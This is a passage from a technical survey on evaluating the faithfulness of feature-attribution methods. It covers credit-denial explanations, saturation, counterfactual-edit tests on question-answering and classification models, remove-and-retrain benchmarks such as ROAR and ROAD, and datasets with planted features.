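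| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first, even though the example has no noise or measurement error and adding a word never lowers the model's output. The top explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one word. For removing C and D together, it predicts a fall of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, but the actual fall is 0.95. Infidelity would penalize this error if its random changes included pairs of words, so even a single criterion can give different results depending on its settings.

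Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of scores could mean that the output depends on the top words, that those words are enough to produce it, or that each score is the effect of removing that word. The example supports their conclusion, because each of these claims can be true or false of the model independently of the others. Averaging the three criteria into one grade would hide the disagreement and still leave open which claim matters to the person using the explanation.

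### Credit denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit denials, which US lenders must by law explain. The lender must tell the applicant the principal reasons for the denial, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would.

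They find good grounds for one choice, the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the profile should reflect the standard for approval, preferably by describing an applicant who only just qualifies. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a more generally favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

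The treatment of interactions remains open. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 evenly:

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds after correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
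| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An applicant whose notice lists only missed payments and inquiries has no reason to check the record of credit use. If that record is wrong, correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so both get zero. Penalties that require both bad factors and penalties that require only one work like the "both words" and "either word" models. Shanklin and colleagues find that the regulations don't specify which of the two rankings to use. Naming an interacting pair as a single reason would avoid the split in this example, but the applicant would also need to know whether to fix one factor or both.

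### Saturation

High confidence causes another difficulty for tests that measure changes in probability. The softmax flattens near 1, so removing strong evidence may barely move the output. Suppose a classifier adds 8 to the log-odds of "positive" for each of two words:

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0.007 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both | 11 | 0.99998 |

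This model is additive in log-odds. In probabilities it is almost exactly the "either word" model, and removing one word lowers the output by only 0.05. An explanation that names either word alone therefore scores 0.05 on both sufficiency, where that is excellent, and comprehensiveness, where it is poor.

The Wells Fargo procedure avoids the flattening by computing scores from log-odds. But on that scale a fall from 0.99998 to 0.953 counts as much as one from 0.953 to 0.007, although only the second changes the decision. Whether that is a fault depends on what people are supposed to learn from the scores.

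Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, suspected saturation in a small study of malnutrition data from Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. They replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and computed

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k)|}{|f(x)|}$$

When Ralinirina and colleagues used SHAP to explain a nearly certain XGBoost model, the score was 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82. With LIME, it stayed between 0.620 and 0.622. For a less confident neural network explained with LIME, it fell from 0.977 to 0.802. They blame XGBoost's overconfidence for its nearly constant scores and conclude that the score can no longer be used to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

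By their formula, however, 0.620 means that the output changed by 38% on average, so removing the features did affect the output. They also treat a high score as a sign that the top features matter, but the formula gives 1 when removing those features changes nothing. The flat curve has at least two possible causes. XGBoost's near-certain predictions may flip in some cases and hold in others, regardless of how many features are removed. Or the model may depend almost entirely on three features that SHAP and LIME both ranked correctly. Removing three features at random would help separate these possibilities. If the score were still 0.620, the test would not distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

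## Checking attributions against predictions on realistically edited text

If an explanation highlights the word "documentary" in a passage about a film, a reader will probably conclude that the model's answer would change if the film were a romance. Replacing "documentary" with "romance" tests that conclusion on an input the model could plausibly receive. Deleting the word doesn't test it, because deletion leaves a gap in the sentence instead of describing another kind of film.

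### Forecasting how a question-answering model reacts

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, built a test from such edits. They stated a hypothesis about how a RoBERTa model reaches its answer, edited the input in ways that would show whether the hypothesis was true, and ran the model on the edited versions. They then tried to forecast the outcome using only the attribution for the original input. They did this for three kinds of question:

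- Comparison questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on two passages. One asks whether two astronauts were both from Germany, and the passages call one French and the other German. Ye and colleagues put the two nationalities into the passages in all four combinations. If the model's answer changed in any version, they counted it as comparing nationalities.
- Bridge questions, also from HotpotQA, contain a main question and a clause that identifies what it is about, such as how many people fit in the arena where a certain hockey team played. The edit adds a sentence about the capacity of another arena. A model that ignores the clause may give the wrong arena's capacity.
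- Adversarial SQuAD questions already come with distractor sentences. The hypothesis is that the model resists all of them.

The first two sets have 50 questions each and the third has 276. The model's answer changed for 52% of the comparison questions, so always forecasting a change would be 52% accurate.

To turn an attribution into a forecast, Ye and colleagues added up the scores $s_i$ of the words $P$ that the edit would change, and forecast a change when the sum exceeded a threshold $t$:

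$$f = \sum_{i \in P} s_i, \qquad \text{forecast a change if } f > t$$

For bridge questions, they divided the importance of the main question by the importance of the whole question, since a high ratio suggests that the model ignores the identifying clause. For SQuAD, they used the importance of the names and numbers in the question. For methods that score pairs of words instead of single words, they added up the scores of all pairs that included a relevant word.

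The table gives forecast accuracy and then AUC, both in percent. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the hypothesis holds ranks above a randomly chosen one where it fails, so an AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the forecast | Comparison | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
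| SHAP | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 / 60.2 | 68.0 / 62.3 | 57.6 / 53.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 / 53.2 | 62.0 / 57.5 | 58.6 / 56.2 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 / 63.6 | 72.0 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 72.5 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

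The last method, which Ye and colleagues introduced, did best on comparison questions by a wide margin. On bridge questions, it got 39 of 50 right and SHAP got 38. Most attributions predicted the model's responses better than its confidence did, which is evidence that they carry information about its behavior on other inputs.

The accuracies are inflated, though, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same questions. For comparison questions, confidence had an AUC of 49.8, so it ranked the questions no better than chance, yet the best threshold still gave an accuracy of 64%, 12 points more than always forecasting a change. The AUC is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

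### Why single-word scores struggle with comparisons

In the documentary example, the question is whether two films are both documentaries, and the model correctly answers yes. Integrated gradients and DiffMask (which learns which words it can blank out without changing the answer) both highlight the two occurrences of "documentary". But the model still answers yes when the text is edited to make either film, or both, a romance. Layer-wise attention attribution gives "documentary" little weight and instead highlights links involving the question. This explanation looks less sensible to a reader, but it correctly predicts that these edits won't change the answer.

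Ye and colleagues suspect that single-word scores fall short because reading comprehension depends on how words relate to each other. An invented case shows how far this can go. A model answers whether two directors have the same nationality, and both are American. Replacing one "American" with "English" changes the answer from yes to no, and replacing both changes it back to yes. If the baseline is the version with two English directors, the Shapley value of each "American" is

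$$\tfrac12(0 - 1) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0$$

Both words score zero even though changing either one flips the answer. Subtracting the effect of each word alone from their joint effect gives the pair a score of $0 - (-1) - (-1) = 2$.

Scoring pairs is not enough by itself. On comparison questions, two of the three pairwise methods did worse than LIME. Archipelago measures an interaction by masking nearly everything except the words in question, and Ye and colleagues point out that this can leave a nonsensical input. Attention attribution keeps the text whole. It applies integrated gradients to the attention weights, which describe how strongly each word draws on each other word, and scales them all from zero up to their real values. But the weights in later layers depend on those in earlier layers, so scaling all of them at once can distort the gradients. The layer-wise version changes one layer's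 weights $A_i$ at a time and lets the model compute the others as usual:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(D, \alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output on the input $D$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Summing the results over all layers gives a score for each pair of words. This change raised the AUC on comparison questions from 63.6 to 87.9, a much larger effect than the choice between words and pairs had. The method avoids unnatural text, but it still creates unnatural internal states, because attention weights scaled toward zero don't occur in normal use.

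When Ye and colleagues reordered the paragraphs, the model often changed its answer, probably because it had learned that answers tend to come early. None of the methods' attribution scores showed this dependence on position.

The forecasts also relied on a person who knew which words to look at and what a high score there should mean. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts made without that help. They wrote yes-or-no scenarios with interchangeable phrases, on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas, and asked GPT-4 to forecast two smaller models' probability of answering yes to new combinations of the phrases. GPT-4 saw ten similar scenarios and the model's answers to them, with or without explanations. Averaged over 12 topics, neither attention scores nor integrated gradients improved its forecasts. An attribution can therefore contain usable information that a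 general reader, or at least GPT-4 in 2023, fails to extract.

### An editor that rewrites the important words

Writing edits by hand limits a test to a few hundred inputs. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) used a second language model to write the edits. They studied autoregressive models, which are trained to predict the next word and, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, are not trained on mask tokens.

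They built the editor by fine-tuning a language model on texts with 5% to 50% of the words masked. Each training example consisted of the masked text, its true label and then the complete text, so the editor learned to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label. They made three editors this way, from two sizes of Pythia and from GPT-J. The test then runs as follows:

1. The classifier labels a text, and an attribution method ranks the words.
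2. Mask the top 10% of the words.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the classifier's second most likely label, and let it fill the gaps.
4. Run the classifier on the result. If its label has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes before the editor reaches the limit. If an attribution method finds the words that matter, the editor should flip more labels with fewer changes. Unlike marginalizing over fill-in words, which samples words that would normally fill the gap, the editor makes changes meant to produce the opposite label.

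The classifier was Gemma-2b in two forms, one fine-tuned on each dataset and one tuned only to follow general instructions. These are flip rates in percent for 200 texts per dataset, with the smallest editor:

| Attribution method | Film reviews, fine-tuned | Film reviews, instruction-tuned | News topics, fine-tuned | News topics, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 67.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
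| Erasure | 56.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 |
| Gradient × input | 32.0 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 22.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.5 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Random words | 22.5 | 21.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 |

Gradient norm, the size of the gradient at each word, did best on film reviews. That may be partly because it marks words that are useful to edit, those where a small change would move the output in any direction. On news topics (AG-News), editing randomly chosen words gave the highest flip rate for the instruction-tuned model. Integrated gradients did poorly, but that result deserves some caution, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps along the path and the method did fairly well in Ye and colleagues' forecasts.

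### Measuring which texts are out-of-distribution

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unusual the edited texts were to the classifier. They used negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to a text, so less probable texts have a higher NLL. They computed the NLL of 200 original texts, set the limit at the 99th percentile, and counted any altered text above it as out-of-distribution. About 1% of ordinary texts therefore also exceed the limit, which depends on the two or three original texts with the highest NLL.

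The table shows the percentage of altered AG-News texts above the limit, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 50%. The ranges cover the six attribution methods used to choose which words to replace.

| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Words from an editor | 4.5–7.8 | 0.9–4.1 |
| Deletion | 11.5–74.9 | 1.9–8.8 |
| Blocked attention | 50.8–79.1 | 0.6–5.1 |
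| Mask token | 85.7–98.2 | 0.5–5.2 |
| "Unk" token | 98.0–99.9 | 0.9–3.8 |

Inserting the "unk" token, which normally stands for an unknown word, put at least 98% of texts outside the instruction-tuned model's range. For the fine-tuned model, it put less than 2% of texts outside the range with five attribution methods and 3.8% with erasure.

Texts full of "unk" are equally unnatural in both columns, but the columns use different models to measure them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier findings that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of ordinary language, and they conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to damaged inputs. The low figures could also mean that the fine-tuned model has become bad at detecting unusual text. But Madsen and colleagues' test, which used a network's internal values, did flag masked texts for RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning.

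NLL also measures the probability of the text rather than the label. A fine-tuned Gemma could assign high probability to a broken news story and still be far too confident that the story is about sports. The figures therefore don't show that confidence is calibrated on either model's altered inputs.

### How the ranking depends on the replacement

For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods by how much masking each method needed to change the label. They did this with each of the three editors and the four cruder replacements, then measured how well the rankings agreed. With the fine-tuned model, all seven rankings agreed closely. With the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the editors agreed with each other.

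They attribute the disagreement to out-of-distribution inputs, which fits the NLL figures. The agreement among editors is weaker support than it appears, because all three were trained on the same examples in the same way and could share the same mistakes. None of the attribution methods uses an editor to compute its scores, so the editor test gives none of them the advantage of a shared removal method, which Pham and colleagues warned about.

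Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used seven language models to measure how much the choice of replacement can change the verdict on an explanation. They kept the 20% of words the explanation ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They did the same with 50 random sets of words of the same size and recorded the win rate, which is how often the explanation's words preserved the prediction better than a random set. Random words would have a win rate of 50%.

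For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on an entailment task, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. Of 28 combinations of model and dataset, five crossed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence when the method changed. The replacement texts aren't fluent (one example is "gorgeous a seductive an"), so neither figure is clearly the right one. The comparison with random words matters more, because in 18 of 56 combinations with deletion the explanation did worse than random words, which a raw sufficiency score would not have revealed.

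### What an edit adds

Editing a word can add information as well as remove it, whereas deletion only removes it. In the running example, "dull plot but superb acting", deleting "but" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.78. An editor that may change only "but" can write "dull plot without superb acting", which is a negative review. The label flips because "without" reverses the meaning of the sentence, so the flip is weak evidence of how much the original prediction depended on "but".

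Editing randomly chosen words provides a baseline for this effect. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, the editor's changes to random words flipped the fine-tuned model's predictions on 22.5% of film reviews, so only a flip rate above that counts in favor of an attribution.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, used a similar measure without such a check. They masked the words that a language model had named as important, asked the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment flipped, and counted how often its classification changed. On long film reviews, replacing three words out of about 213 changed GPT-4o's classification 44% of the time. When the model saw an edited review with the opposite label before naming the words, the figure was 46%, or two more reviews out of 100, too few to separate from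 chance. The model also occasionally changed words it had been told to leave alone.

A capable language model may hardly need attributions to make edits that flip a classifier's label. In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) gave large language models a list of words that an attribution method had marked as important for a BERT classifier, and asked them to rewrite the text so that its label changed. On film reviews, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 flipped 95% to 96.5% of labels with the list and 93.5% to 96% without it.

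Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of attributions and the quality of the edits. On news topics, the rankings by sufficiency and by edit quality matched perfectly, but they covered only four methods, and two random orders of four items match one time in 24. Plain gradients were a clear exception to the correlation. With the same Qwen model on news topics, they had the lowest comprehensiveness (0.12, against 0.53 for LIME) but by far the highest flip rate (77%, against 45%), though with much heavier rewriting. The attributions also described BERT, while the language model that wrote each edit judged whether the label had changed. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether attributions forecast the behavior of the model they explain.

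### The editor's habits

*RATE* (2024) studied reward models, which score other models' responses during training, by using a language model to rewrite responses with one attribute changed. The rewriting can also make unintended changes, such as tidying the grammar. *RATE* therefore rewrites the rewrite to restore the original attribute and compares the two rewritten versions. Because both versions have been rewritten, the unintended changes should cancel on average. However, an attribution explains the prediction for a single text, and the changes may not cancel in each case.

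*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) relies on inspecting the rewrites instead. The language model that edits the text may declare an edit impossible, a second model judges each rewrite, and automatic checks reject any rewrite shorter than 0.75 or longer than 1.30 times the original. These checks catch gross errors but could miss a subtle change of tone.

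Even a perfect editor would need to know what should stay the same. If an edit changes a job applicant's gender, for example, someone must decide whether to also change the applicant's education and work experience when these depend on gender in the population. The dispute over independent and plausible replacement raised much the same question. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) made the choice explicit by specifying a causal model for each of three datasets: job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about violence at work. Changing one attribute also changes whatever depends on it in the causal model. GPT-4o then writes the new text from the updated attributes, keeping the same invented author and outline.

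Toker and colleagues compared explanations of attributes, instead of words, with the known effect of each change on the classifier's output. They mainly measured how often an explanation correctly ordered the effects of two changes. A method that asks a language model to edit the text directly got 49% right, about the same as guessing. The best method, which looked for a similar real example with the changed attribute, got 74%. Earlier work had found the opposite on restaurant reviews edited by hand. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because language models imitate human editing well, so they do well when human edits are the standard.

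The reversal shows that the source of the edits can affect which explanation scores best. But the new standard isn't neutral, because GPT-4o wrote all the texts and the matching method draws its examples from the same pool.

### Attributions computed from edits

Some recent methods use edits to produce importance scores, not only to check them. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, work with tables of medical data. For one patient, they generate 50 altered records that change the classifier's prediction and 50 that fail to. For each feature, they estimate the distribution of its values in the successful group, $p$, and in the failed group, $q$, and score the feature by how little the two overlap:

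$$d_1(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)\, dx}{\int \max(p, q)\, dx}$$

If blood sugar is spread evenly from 100 to 140 in the successful records and from 130 to 170 in the failed ones, the score is 0.86. A feature with identical distributions in both groups scores 0.

Conti and colleagues report better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than established methods on two datasets. Their scores varied more from run to run than those of an earlier method based on the same kind of edits. Each score also measures only one feature, so the method can miss comparisons just as single-word scores do. If a prediction changes only when two yes-or-no features differ, each feature is "yes" equally often in the successful and the failed records, and both features score zero.

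*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) trains a small module to edit a language model's internal state. The module learns from pairs of inputs that lead to different behavior, finding changes to the state at each word that reproduce the difference. Integrated gradients then divides the credit among those changes. To check these attributions, the method sets one change to zero, reruns the later layers and measures how far the output moves. This compares the attributions directly with the model's behavior. However, keeping all the learned changes except one creates a combination that the module was not trained to produce, which raises the same problem as unfamiliar inputs, but in the model's internal state.

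## Retraining tests and datasets with known important features

Realistic edits keep an input ordinary, but their results depend on what the editor writes. Researchers can avoid relying on a model's confidence on unusual inputs in two other ways. They can remove the features with the highest attribution scores from every example and train a new model on the altered data, so that the gaps are no longer out of distribution. They can also build a dataset in which a model must use certain features to succeed, then check whether attribution methods identify those features.

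### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the retraining test, which they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It works like this:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 50%, with the average color.
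3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat with other shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%.
5. Repeat with pixels chosen at random. A good attribution should lower accuracy more than random choice does.

Randomly removing pixels shows why retraining matters, as it did in Carter and colleagues' experiments. Blanking a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.5%.

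Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three photograph datasets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) mostly did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

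They also ran the opposite test, in which the new network receives only the highest-scoring pixels. The table shows accuracy in percent on Food 101, where a network trained on whole photographs gets 84.5%. In both columns, 10% of the pixels remain visible.

| Ranking of pixels | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Gradient | 78.8 | 78.4 |
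| Integrated gradients | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.1 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 74.2 | 15.7 |

Sufficiency can be tested with retraining by keeping only the top pixels, and comprehensiveness by removing them. SmoothGrad is the best method in the table when the top pixels are kept and the worst when they are removed. A new network does equally well with the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad scores highest and the tenth it scores lowest. Signs may be part of the reason, because the lowest scores are large negative numbers, and Hooker and colleagues suggest that the size of a score may be a better indicator of importance than its sign. But squaring the scores of a single attribution made it only slightly better than random.

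### Whose features does retraining find?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. The difference shows up in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate the test. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

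and the label is 1 if $z > 0$. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features contain the signal $z$, while all 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 features without signal as the most important and removed them first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it held until those 12 were gone, which they take as proof that ROAR correctly exposes a bad ranking.

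However, the original linear model uses those 12 features to infer $\eta$ and subtract the noise from the other four. Removing them disrupts this subtraction, so the fall in accuracy reflects how the original model uses its features. A retrained model can separate signal from noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR and the retraining test that Decker and colleagues ran for ReCalX both measure which features a new model would need.

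Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that ROAR can also wrongly reject a correct attribution when features are redundant. Suppose a classifier relies on "superb" in "a superb, brilliant film", and an attribution correctly marks that word. If "superb" is removed, a new classifier can learn from "brilliant" and stay accurate, so ROAR would reject the attribution.

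### Recursive ROAR for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with redundancy by recomputing the attributions after each retraining. They mask the top 10% of the words, retrain, compute new attributions with the retrained model, mask the next 10%, and repeat. Once "superb" is masked, the retrained model has to use "brilliant", which a faithful attribution will then select for masking in the next round.

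Let $p(r)$ be the model's performance after masking a share $r$ of the words by importance, and $b(r)$ its performance after masking the same share at random. They summarize the result as

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - p(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - b(1)\bigr)\,dr}$$

A score of 0% means no better than random. A score of 100% would mean that performance falls at once to the level of a completely masked text. These are some of the scores, in percent, for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa:

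| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories), LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories), RoBERTa | | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

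Integrated gradients did best on film reviews and worst on the stories, although it takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. On SNLI, it was the worst method for one model and the best for the other. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that developers need to test attributions on their own task and model.

Recursion makes the other objection worse. After the first round, the attributions describe retrained models, so the score applies to a kind of model rather than a particular one. The repeated training also makes the test impractical for large language models. Madsen and colleagues kept the recursion but dropped the retraining in their later work on masked fine-tuning, so every attribution describes the same model.

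### Clues in the pattern of removal

A retrained model can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this extra cue. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured its strength by training networks on CIFAR-10 using only the pattern of removed pixels. Accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images.

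When the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good attribution highlights removes the object but leaves a hole in the same place. The new network learns to classify the image from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score. Text can leak the label in a similar way. If "bad" is removed only from negative reviews, a review that still contains "bad" is probably positive.

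Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), hides the gaps. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbors}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors})$$

If neighboring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves their equations together. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and computed the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

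| Rankings compared | Gaps filled with one color | Gaps filled from neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the most vs. the least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing the most vs. the least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs. without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs. without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

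ROAD skips retraining because retraining hardly changes the ranking of attribution methods once the removed pixels are filled in well. Testing one method this way took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

Filling in removed pixels from their neighbors probably introduces its own bias. It can restore a single missing pixel quite well, but not the middle of a large hole, so removing the pixels an attribution marks destroys more information when they form compact areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias toward compact areas in both ROAR and ROAD. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%, even though neither choice used any information about the network.

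They then blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring can't add information about the network, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better score alone doesn't show that an attribution is more informative. That is true, but blurring can make existing information easier to use, since averaging noisy scores over neighboring pixels may produce a better ranking, so the random rectangle is the more convincing result.

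This preference may explain part of VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects. The preference would also fit VarGrad's poor result on ImageNet when only the top 10% of pixels remained. A new network trained on those pixels reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for randomly chosen pixels, which are spread over the whole photograph. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect, where smoothing one method's maps was enough for it to match two other methods.

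### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes one network and uses it to test every attribution method. As in counterfactual training, it removes features at random, so the gaps contain no clue to the label. It removes at most a fixed share of the input.

The test then removes no more of each text than fine-tuning did. Suppose the limit is 10% of a 100-word text, and an attribution marks 40 words as important. The test removes 10 of the 40 at random, records whether the predicted label is still correct, and averages over many draws. Removing all 40 would leave far larger gaps than the fine-tuning texts had. The score depends on accuracy rather than confidence, but it describes the fine-tuned network, not the original.

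Zheng and colleagues tested their measure, F-Fidelity, by degrading an attribution method in steps with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. Ranking these versions is easier than ranking LIME against integrated gradients, which may make different kinds of errors. Random changes also tend to scatter a compact map, so a measure that simply gave compact maps higher scores could also do well on images.

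### Planting a feature the model must use

A planted feature is known to be important only if the model can't succeed without it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an early benchmark with planted features and found that some attribution methods gave too much credit to less important features. Zhou and colleagues dispute its ground truth about which features matter, arguing that a model trained to recognize backgrounds could ignore a planted object, even one that predicts the label, because the background is enough.

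Their own design rules this out by making the original labels useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a new label by coin flip. Nothing in the original photographs now predicts the label.
2. Change part of every photograph labeled positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colors.
3. Train a network. If it is right more than 95% of the time, it must be using the change.
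4. Measure what share of the attribution, ignoring signs, falls in the area where the change appears or could have appeared. It should be close to 100%.

Of 100 training runs, 70 reached the required accuracy. SHAP, the best of five methods, put an average of 69% of its attribution in the right area. That area covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored 40%. Methods often found a watermark more easily than the place where one was missing, although a missing watermark makes a photograph negative.

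The share is a harsh measure because many tiny scores add up. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the pixels. Its pixels each have a score of 1, and all others have a score of 0.05. The watermark stands out clearly, but its share of the total score is only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or 51%.

The results for attention on text are much worse. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained an LSTM with attention. The model was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles, yet they received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words. A likely reason is that an LSTM's vector for each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so the model can get information about an article by attending to its neighbors.

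In a harder version, the articles in only one half of each review predicted the label. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, while the useless ones received 12.6%. Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models found the articles almost perfectly in the simple version but sometimes selected useless articles in the harder one.

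### FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) generates images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can omit any of these parts without leaving a hole in the picture.

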